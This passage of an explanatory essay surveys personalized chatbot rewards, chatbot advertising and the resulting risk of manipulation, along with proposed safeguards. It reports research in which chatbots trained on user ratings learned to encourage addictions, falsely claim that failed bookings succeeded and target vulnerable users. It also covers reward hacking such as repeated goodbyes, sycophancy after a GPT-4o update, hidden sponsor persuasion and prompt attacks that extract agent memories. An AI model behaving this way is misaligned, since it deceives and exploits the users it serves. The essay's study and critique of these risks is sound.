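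These auctions consider an ad's relevance as well as the advertiser's bid, typically by multiplying the two. If one advertiser bids $4 per click for an ad with a relevance score of 0.5, and another bids $3 for an ad with a score of 0.8, the second wins by 2.4 to 2.0. A better prediction of what interests the user is therefore worth money to the company that runs the auction.

News reports differ on whether OpenAI uses old conversations to choose ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the ads depend on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. But *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uses people's history to personalize ads in Brazil, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* describes the same practice in the United States. These reports may all be right,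 because OpenAI says its use of context beyond the current conversation depends on the country and the user's settings.

OpenAI also collects data on what people do after seeing an ad, through tools that advertisers can install to report purchases and other actions on their websites. Advertisers can ask OpenAI to optimize ads for those actions instead of clicks. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or have OpenAI optimize for an outcome. OpenAI can therefore connect conversations to purchases for at least some users, which very few organizations could do before.

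OpenAI does not specify on its help page which signals its ad system takes from a user's broader activity, so outsiders can't tell whether they include ratings of answers. Because the advertiser supplies the ad's headline and description, the system mainly decides which ad a person sees. This is closer to choosing an audience than to fitting the wording to someone's personality.

OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see private conversations, and that users control how it personalizes their ads. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the company also keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. If OpenAI keeps to this, its ads will be very different from the chatbots in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. It has a strong commercial reason to keep to it, since people would trust ChatGPT less if they suspected that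 advertisers could pay to influence its answers. But the company also plans to explore how businesses could interact with users "in more native ways", which could make ads harder to tell apart from answers.

A shopping chatbot can favor a sponsor to very different degrees. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares several of these in an experiment where people choose an eBook that they actually receive. One version of the chatbot lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally. Another tries to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and a third does so while hiding its intentions. Only the third clearly has a hidden goal, but users may find it hard to tell which kind of chatbot they are talking to.

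According to *LLM Ads Explained*, Google and Microsoft, like OpenAI, show ads with their AI answers, while the AI search company Perplexity has given up on advertising. Meta has run an advertising business for much longer than OpenAI, and AdLlama shows that the company already trains language models on what people click.

### Is this a new capability?

Gârbacea supports personalized models but argues that they create a new danger. Traditional advertising has to appeal broadly, while a model that knows someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could write whatever would most persuade that person. Gârbacea also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want toward what is profitable and then appears only to give them what they want. The argument is plausible, but Gârbacea doesn't test it.

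The opposing view is that advertisers have long been able to predict behavior directly, which is more useful to them than predicting approval. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey of the field, dates the use of predicted clicks as a reward for ad-writing models to 2019. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model to write ads that get more clicks than those written by merchants or platform staff. Meta's delivery system already predicts which users are likely to click or buy, and it learns from what they do. Adding a prediction of which ads people will like might improve such a system a little, but past purchases are surely a better guide to future purchases than predicted approval is.

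The skeptics are mostly right that predicted approval is of little use for choosing ordinary ads. A company with plenty of purchase data has no reason to rank messages by predicted approval, and for a company without that data, predicted approval would be only a weak proxy for purchases. Even for the persuasion reward model in *Science*, which was trained directly on attitude change, personal data added less than one point.

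But the comparison with existing ads overlooks two differences. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that people tell a chatbot what they want in much more detail than they would in a search query, and refine it as the conversation goes on. The chatbot also gives advice. Someone who sees a banner for a fitness tracker knows that the manufacturer paid for it, but someone who asks a chatbot which tracker to buy expects an honest answer and has no obvious reason to suspect that it serves a sponsor.

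The main new danger is that a chatbot that people trust for advice could secretly serve someone else's interests. This doesn't require a personalized reward model, although training on approval could make the chatbot more pleasant and harder to suspect. Preference laundering, if it happens, would also be new, because an ad system can't hold months of conversation with the people it targets. To test for it, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to chatbots with or without a commercial goal, then track what the participants want and buy over many months.

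## Can manipulation emerge when nobody intends it?

Manipulation can emerge without anyone intending it, at least in simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to encourage addictions and cover up failed bookings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, a chatbot learned to give harmful advice to those users and sensible advice to everyone else. In live products, training on users' reactions has produced flattery and some odd habits, but no company appears to have reported manipulation this selective. No one appears to have tested whether a personalized reward model makes such manipulation more or less likely.

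Sabour and colleagues had to give their chatbot a hidden goal. Training on ratings can produce manipulation without one, because it reinforces whatever raises the ratings, and telling people what they want to hear often does. Ordinary RLHF offers some protection, since the model has no information about the paid raters who will judge its answers. That protection is weaker when the ratings come from users, who tell the chatbot about themselves before rating its answers.

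### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another AI model rated each conversation from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to produce more of the first kind and fewer of the second.

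| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants encouragement for a problem behavior, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
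| Politics | Reveals a political view in a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

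### Finding the vulnerable 2%

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is least realistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate a hard truth, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their problem behavior, and the others did not. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a memory feature keeps. Vulnerable users' profiles suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people.

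Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to single them out. After training, it encouraged a user whose profile described them as gullible, but gave sound advice to a nearly identical user described as independent.

A profile that calls someone gullible makes this too easy, so the researchers tried subtler clues in a population where half the users were vulnerable. In one version, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Any clue that predicts who will reward bad advice can be enough, even if it doesn't describe a weakness, and a user vector might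 provide such a clue.

### Why tests and remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. The scores of the therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users were indistinguishable from the original model's. A general test is unlikely to include the clues that trigger the harmful behavior, and a model that mistreats one user in fifty can still have a good average score.

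The researchers then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's test scores, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Another remedy used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was worse at catching. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed many harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

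Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably reveal a plan to exploit anyone either. When the researchers let the therapy model write private notes before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of these settings, with half of the users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 with model size) but more in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). Telling the models in the advice setting that they were therapists removed the link between size and harm. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting when a user wants approval.

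Eshuijs and colleagues examined seven safety tests and considered only the sycophancy test a useful predictor of which models would turn harmful, and it worked well only in the advice setting. They also trained two models without safety training, which became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. This suggests that safety training made the larger chat models less harmful.

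### What simulated users can show

These experiments are good evidence that chatbots can learn to manipulate through training when some users reward it. They can't show how many real people would reward it, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. Some details were also unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting who tried something harmful enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly.

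However, the harmful results were not simply built in. Eshuijs and colleagues found that the ratings also rewarded harmless habits, such as asking the user questions in the therapy and advice settings, so a model could improve its score without doing harm. Before training, the model rarely behaved harmfully outside the advice setting, and the harmful strategies emerged during training from random variation in its answers.

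An AI playing a user may also have quirks that no person shares. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated ratings agreed poorly with another AI model's. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), AI agents trained on multistep tasks with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards in training but did worse in later tests than agents trained with a more varied one. A chatbot's success at pleasing a simulated user may therefore be weak evidence that it would please people.

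The equivalent experiment on real people would be hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but such companion apps may also attract people who were already in distress.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

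Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't, is a milder form of the same problem. It works on almost everyone, and the chatbot doesn't need to identify anyone's particular weakness.

Human raters reward agreement less than critics often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable responses were in three sets of human comparisons. In two sets, raters chose the more agreeable response about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, the gap was only 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23 points.

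*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that policy training can amplify even a slight preference among raters for agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, strong training (β = 5) can raise that answer's share of the model's responses from 20% to 40%.

AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write a grading rubric for supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and the rubric penalized responses that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy, and on opposite rubrics. Although nobody had asked for agreement, training on the original rubrics produced inappropriate agreement slightly more often than training on the opposite ones (39.9% versus 36.9% of the time).

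The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and concluded by April 27 that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

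The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did. Because several changes were introduced together, we can't tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the ratings.

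OpenAI had warning signs before the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, and a flattering model should do well on those.

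### Training on live reactions

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a Love reaction, a heart emoji. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. The reward model was not personalized. The researchers combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to chatbots trained with different weights on the Love score.

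| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% increase amounted to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

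The "bye" column is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the highest weight on Love, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Nobody intended this behavior, though it is annoying rather than manipulative. Less visibly, the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

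Predicting several later behaviors may be safer than predicting one reaction. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues tried this with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). Their model predicts 39 signals, such as whether the user will agree, complain, gain an insight or return within a few days. The researchers used different combinations of these signals to pick the best of four candidate replies in simulated conversations. The table shows the changes compared with picking replies at random.

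| What the choice rewarded | Predicted chance of return (points) | Words per user message | Messages showing distress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long user messages | −1.1 | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| Return visits only | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Agreement only | +1.5 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| A mix of 26 signals | +1.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Rewarding agreement alone seemed to make users more likely to return, and they showed less distress, but they also wrote less. Zhu and colleagues think users were disclosing less distress rather than feeling less. Rewarding long messages led users to dwell on their problems. The mix of 26 signals did as well on predicted returns as agreement alone, without these side effects.

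Slingshot then trained a chatbot on the mix and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 real users, with a similar number using the old version. The share of users who returned after one day rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the share who returned after seven days rose by 2.6. Users also expressed more insight and positive emotion and agreed with the chatbot more. People could have come back because their mental health improved or because they became more dependent on the chatbot. A company that profits from return visits has a reason to prefer the first explanation, but the test did not measure either one.

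Monitoring several behaviors makes it easier to notice when one of them is misleading, but doesn't prevent reward hacking. When the researchers trained a model more directly on the same mix, its replies more than doubled in length without becoming more useful.

### Would a separate reward for each user help?

The best argument for personalized rewards is that they stop some people's tastes from determining everyone's answers. *From Correctness to Preference* proves that choosing a response with knowledge of the user is never worse, on average, than choosing one response for all. Suppose half of users prefer answer A with probability 80% and the other half with probability 20%. Giving everyone the same answer satisfies 50% of preferences, while choosing for each user satisfies 80%. A user who wants blunt criticism could receive it even if most people prefer praise. OpenAI promised more personalization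 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, partly because one default personality can't suit everyone.

However, the proof assumes that the model has accurate information about each user's preferences and that satisfying them is always good. In the therapy simulation, encouraging a gambler satisfies the gambler's preference, so it would count as a gain under these assumptions.

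A shared reward model might protect vulnerable people. Suppose 2% of users always prefer encouragement to gamble and everyone else prefers sound advice, so encouragement wins only 2% of comparisons. A shared reward model that can't distinguish between users will give encouragement a low score for everyone, whereas an accurate personalized one will give it a high score for the people it harms. The protection is weaker if the conversation reveals who is vulnerable, because a shared reward model can use that information too. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would worsen the effects they found.

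Scarce data is another danger, because a model fitted to a few choices can overfit, as Cai and colleagues warn. If the three replies a user liked all happened to contain compliments, the model may give higher scores to replies that compliment the user. A policy trained on those scores would then produce more compliments.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes earlier experiments on overoptimization, in which true quality first rose and then fell as training moved the policy further from its starting point. It also argues that the amount of preference data limits how much real improvement training can achieve, so a reward learned from one person's few choices may justify only light training. Mistakes would also be harder to notice, because a bad habit that appears with one user might never show up in a company's statistics, whereas Meta could spot the extra goodbyes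 across a million messages.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest direct test. The researchers took a reward model that was already good at recognizing safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' choices. When those choices came from two datasets of simulated users, the model's accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Its accuracy barely changed after training on real people's judgments of Reddit summaries, where tastes differed less. Individual reward models also preserved the preferences of a simulated user who disagreed with the majority two thirds of the time, but a shared model did not. The study tested only reward models, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on them would manipulate anyone.

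Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested personalization without a personalized reward by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user just before a question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. Information about a user can therefore increase sycophancy even without further training.

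A direct test would repeat the therapy simulation with chatbots that differ only in whether their reward model is shared or personalized. On current evidence, personalized rewards seem more likely to worsen manipulation when people approve of things that harm them, and to reduce sycophancy when people sincerely want the truth.

### Satisfying a preference or changing it

A chatbot can also earn more approval by changing what a person wants, as in the preference laundering that Gârbacea warns of. Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for tough criticism but approves of only 60% of its replies, because the criticism often misses the point. The chatbot could raise its approval rate to 90% by becoming a better critic. It could also reach 90% if months of praise led the writer to want praise, which is much easier to produce. A reward model retrained on the writer's latest choices would record the same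 improvement in both cases.

Changing someone's preferences isn't always manipulation. A teacher can get a student to enjoy poetry by showing them good poems. The writer's case is more troubling because the praise exploits a wish for reassurance and doesn't improve the writing.

Williams and colleagues call the behavior in their own experiments feedback gaming. Their chatbots exploited flaws in how users gave feedback, but did not change the users' values in a lasting way. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so training had little opportunity to reward a chatbot for changing someone over time. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to produce a significant increase in harmful behavior.

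Longer-term rewards would change this incentive. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, and Ash's training already includes predictions of whether users will return days later. Such rewards should discourage flattery that people soon regret. But they also reward a chatbot for making people easier to satisfy, since this would raise its reward in every later conversation. Neither OpenAI nor Ash's developer has reported evidence that this happened.

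A long randomized trial, like the one needed to test for preference laundering, could detect such a change. One group would use a chatbot trained on people's approval, and the other would use a chatbot that wasn't. Every few months, both groups would judge the same fixed set of responses. If the first group came to prefer the kinds of responses that were easiest for its chatbot to produce, rising approval would be a warning sign.

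## What can developers build in to limit misuse?

Developers can keep individual tastes out of safety decisions, store less about each user and add noise to the training data. Most of these safeguards protect users from outsiders or from accidents in training, and few would stop the company that holds the model from misusing it. The evidence that users can be protected directly is weak. In three studies, warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted ads. A trial of AI literacy training had promising results, but it was small and involved no real money.

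### Bounded personalization

Gârbacea proposes bounded personalization, which limits the kinds of behavior a model may adapt to its user. The limits depend on who bears the consequences. A model may adapt to a preference for bullet points, which mostly affects the user, but not to a preference for misinformation, which can also harm other people.

| What the model may do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
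| Adapt only with transparency, user control and limits on reinforcing harmful patterns | Value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations, vulnerable people |
| Treat everyone the same | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that could harm others |

Under this scheme, a user who votes down every mention of a drug's side effects would still hear about them. Gârbacea also uses the scheme to answer the complaint that personalization creates billions of different systems that nobody can hold to a common standard. But this is a position paper and doesn't test the scheme.

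The weak point is the freedom to adapt style, because style can persuade. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that people rated political ads about 0.15 to 0.2 points more persuasive on a five-point scale when the text suited their level of openness. Style may explain only part of this difference, since the effect was much smaller when Simchon and colleagues varied only the wording.

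Length may matter more than tone. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to roughly match their length and speed. A company could therefore give longer sales pitches to people who like long answers without breaking Gârbacea's rules.

Gârbacea also counts emphasis as style. A chatbot might tell a user who likes upbeat answers that most patients tolerate a drug well, and tell a more cautious user that one patient in ten stops taking it. Both statements could be true, but the first user would be missing something important. A better rule would require the model to give both users the same important facts, whatever the tone.

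Special protection for vulnerable people requires the system to work out who is vulnerable, which is what a manipulator wants to know. Developers could avoid identifying them by applying the safeguards to everyone who discusses certain topics, such as gambling or debt.

### Are personalized models inherently more dangerous?

Gârbacea considers the objection that personalized models are inherently more dangerous than shared ones. On this view, manipulation and filter bubbles follow from building any system that learns and adapts to individual psychology, so developers can't fix them and nobody should build such a system. Gârbacea replies that shared models influence people too, by imposing the majority's norms, and that the risks of personalization are manageable while the drawbacks of refusing it are "certain and ongoing".

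The critics are right that bounded personalization limits how a company uses what it knows about a person, but the company still has that knowledge. But "inherently" is too strong given current evidence. In the largest persuasion experiments, personal data added less than half a point on a 100-point scale, and the user vectors in public datasets were nearly interchangeable.

The same evidence weakens Gârbacea's reply. If personalized reward models predict real people's choices only slightly better than shared ones, users lose little when developers refuse to build them. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text tasks, but a chatbot can personalize a lot with a memory feature or an instruction to keep answers brief. The benefits and the dangers probably grow together, because user vectors that greatly improved a service would have to contain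 a lot of information about each person.

### A shared safety model beside the personal score

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their personalized reward model does not enforce safety limits, and they suggest pairing such models with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe responses. Keeping the safety model separate makes sense because it would never train on individuals' choices. Dong and colleagues found that training a reward model on simulated individuals' choices could make it worse at recognizing safe answers.

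It also matters how developers combine the two scores. If they add them, a response that a user loves can make up for a poor safety score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) multiplies them instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

If the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both from 0 to 1, a response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Developers could replace the helpfulness score with a personalized score, but multiplication alone wouldn't stop mild manipulation. A flattering answer with a personalized score of 1.0 and a safety score of 0.8 would get a reward of 0.8, while a blunt, completely safe answer with a personalized score of 0.7 would get 0.7. Developers would therefore also need a minimum safety score.

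Developers shouldn't base the safety standard on what users approve of. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) analyzes users who agree on what is harmful but tolerate different amounts of it. The only limit they all support is the most tolerant user's. If three people tolerate 1, 2 and 10 units of risk, they agree only that more than 10 is too much. A safety model that learned this consensus would do little to protect the most cautious user, and a single user who wanted encouragement to gamble could raise the limit for everyone.

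Some people need stricter limits than others. *SafeCRS* (2026) trains a movie recommender with a penalty for suggesting films that contain anything on a user's list of things to avoid. Someone recovering from alcoholism, for example, might not want to see films about drinking. A sensible compromise is to let personal settings tighten the shared limits but never loosen them. The list would need protection, since it may reveal a person's vulnerabilities.

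A shared safety model blocks only the harms it can detect. *Safe-Completions* defines safety as following a content policy, and a chatbot that always recommends a sponsor's fitness tracker might not violate any rule about dangerous content. AI judges had a similar weakness when researchers tried them as a remedy in simulated feedback training, because harmful behavior survived in borderline cases. The company also writes the policy, so it can leave out rules against behavior that makes money.

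### Profiles that users can read

Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a model has learned about them, and wants developers to represent preferences in a form people can understand. A persona written in words is easy to show to the person it describes, but it may be wrong. The personas that Ryan and colleagues generated matched the people they described only somewhat more often than they matched strangers.

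A user vector is harder to read because its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Doubling a feature and halving the user's weight on it leaves every score the same. Eldagla and colleagues therefore looked at the kinds of responses the whole vector rewards and compared these with 11 named concepts. They did this for the part of the reward that all users share. They interpreted individual vectors only for invented users, whose true tastes they knew, so nobody yet knows how well the technique would explain a real person's profile.

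A well-designed, readable profile would let someone find and remove an entry such as "responds well to reassurance", but it would also be easier for a marketer inside the company to use. The company could also display a summary while using a separate, hidden vector to choose the responses. Developers can check for this by testing whether deleting an entry changes the model's scores, as it should.

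### Keeping outsiders out

Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, stress that each privacy safeguard protects against particular observers, so hiding information from one doesn't hide it from the others. In their example, a scheduling assistant remembers a user's medical restriction and uses it to book an appointment. The cloud provider may see the assistant retrieve the memory, while the booking service sees only the chosen time.

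Access limits, such as passwords and staff permissions, keep people from opening the stored profile but don't stop the chatbot from disclosing it. Lin and colleagues describe one attack that extracts private memories just by prompting an agent, and another that gets an agent to include stored secrets in the data it sends to outside tools. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to the information it needs for the task before it deals with a third party.

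Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a trained model. Developers add random noise during training so that including or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε means stronger protection. A common, looser version also allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. Randomized response, a standard way to protect people's choices between responses, records the true choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. The table compares three values of ε. The last column comes from *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), which trained a small language model on privatized choices and measured its win rate on a test set.

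| ε | Largest change in any probability | Choices recorded correctly | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| 2.0 | 7.39 times | 88.1% | 60.7% |

Hiding which response a user preferred does little good if the prompt identifies the user. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The paper's method protects the whole record: the prompt, both responses and the user's choice. It adds noise only when training the reward model, which developers can then use to rank responses without further loss of privacy.

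In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for departing from the starting policy, this method fell short of the best possible policy by 0.024 points. Adding noise to the training of both the reward model and the policy left a shortfall of 0.059 points. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model and with noise added to the training updates, left a shortfall of 0.270 points. With a weaker penalty, this direct method did about as well as the first method.

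Cho and Sun also derive how the cost of privacy depends on the amount of data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the error has this form, where n is the number of comparisons:

extra error from privacy / ordinary error = 1 / (n × ε²)

Differential privacy is much better suited to the shared part of a personalized reward model than to the user vectors. At ε = 0.1, it adds 1% to the error with 10,000 comparisons but doubles the error with 100. A company can easily collect 10,000 comparisons from all its users, but rarely from one person. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) studies models that have both a shared representation, which users learn together, and separate parameters for each user.

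More fundamentally, differential privacy hides the individual influence that a user vector is meant to record. Lin and colleagues point out that removing the only user of a personal system removes what it was supposed to learn. Protecting each choice separately doesn't solve this, because the protection weakens as choices accumulate. If one fact about a person affects 100 choices, each protected at ε = 0.1, the standard guarantee for that fact is only ε = 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

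In Cho and Sun's method, the company sees the original records and adds the noise itself, so the noise protects users from someone who obtains the trained model, but not from the company. Randomized response can protect users from the company if their devices scramble the choices before sending them, although the company would still see the prompts.

### Binding the company itself

The easiest way to prevent misuse of a profile is not to create it. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights to five comparisons from a new user, predictions became 1.2 percentage points less accurate than with the shared weights alone. A company with similar results would improve its product by discarding the personal weights. Where personal data helps, a little may be enough. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) cites research in which a few selected interactions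 gave high-quality personalization without the user's full history. But the company decides how much data to keep, and it may want to keep everything in case the data becomes valuable.

Deleting a fact is hard because it can survive in a summary, a revised prompt or a skill that the system learned from it. Lin and colleagues describe methods that mark a memory as deleted and check that the system stops using it, but these don't prove that every copy is gone. With Cai and colleagues' method, a company could easily delete a user's two weights, but the user's choices would still have influenced the reward functions that everyone shares. The weights matter more for targeting because the shared functions aren't specific to any one user.

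A company could also separate preference data from advertising by using different databases, different staff and no common user IDs. This would block the most direct route to misuse, linking user vectors to purchase records. But the separation fails if a label such as "needs reassurance" ends up in a memory that the ad system can read, and an ad system that reads the current conversation may not need the vector. The company also controls both systems and can reconnect them at any time, so users have to rely on legal duties and outside testing to make sure they stay separate.

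Storing profiles on users' devices offers stronger protection. With a model as simple as Cai and colleagues', a phone could hold the two weights, receive several candidate responses and their shared scores from the company's server, and choose one response. The company would never need a copy of the profile. However, if the user replies, the phone normally sends the server the conversation so far, including the response it chose. After enough conversations, the company could estimate the weights from these choices.

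Lin and colleagues describe a system in which the user's device replaces sensitive phrases with placeholders before uploading them, though the surrounding text may still reveal the hidden information. Secure hardware can also keep a cloud operator from reading data during processing, as long as the hardware is sound. These measures limit what the company can do, but the company usually writes the app too and could release an update that starts uploading the profile.

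### Warnings and detection tools

Users can't inspect a company's databases, but a warning might help them resist a targeted message. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three studies with people who were high or low in openness. Each participant rated five political ads that didn't match their openness and ten that did. Five of the matched ads came with a pop-up warning. In the later studies, the warning was that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of psychological microtargeting. The table shows the differences in rated persuasiveness on a five-point scale.

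| Study | Participants | Advantage of matched ads | Reduction with a warning | Share of advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

Only the reduction in Study 2b was statistically significant, and barely so. Carrella and colleagues consider all three reductions negligible because they were reliably smaller than 0.126 points, but 0.126 points is 59–85% of the advantage the warnings were meant to remove. The confidence intervals are compatible with warnings removing about 40% of that advantage in Study 1 and about two thirds in Study 2b. The studies support the title's claim that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage, but they don't show that warnings are useless.

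The warnings might work differently outside the experiment. Participants knew the match was based on their answers to a personality survey, and they might have objected more if someone had secretly inferred their personality. Carrella and colleagues also suggest that some people may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad suited them. The studies measured ratings, so they can't show whether a warning would stop someone from clicking or donating.

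A warning tool also needs a way to detect targeting. Carrella and colleagues used the model from *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, which its developers presented as a first step toward a tool that alerts people to targeted text. Its predictions were only weakly related to readers' actual personalities. Even an accurate model would raise many false alarms, because an ad can suit someone's personality by chance. Suppose that 5 of every 100 ads are targeted, and a tool flags all of them along with 30% of the others. It would flag about 34 ads, and only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. The tool would also need a personality profile of the user, creating another sensitive record.

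People can learn to recognize some targeted ads themselves. In an earlier experiment, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explained extraversion to participants and told them their own scores, which made them better at spotting ads aimed at their personality. As Carrella and colleagues point out, that experiment didn't test whether the ads became less persuasive.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

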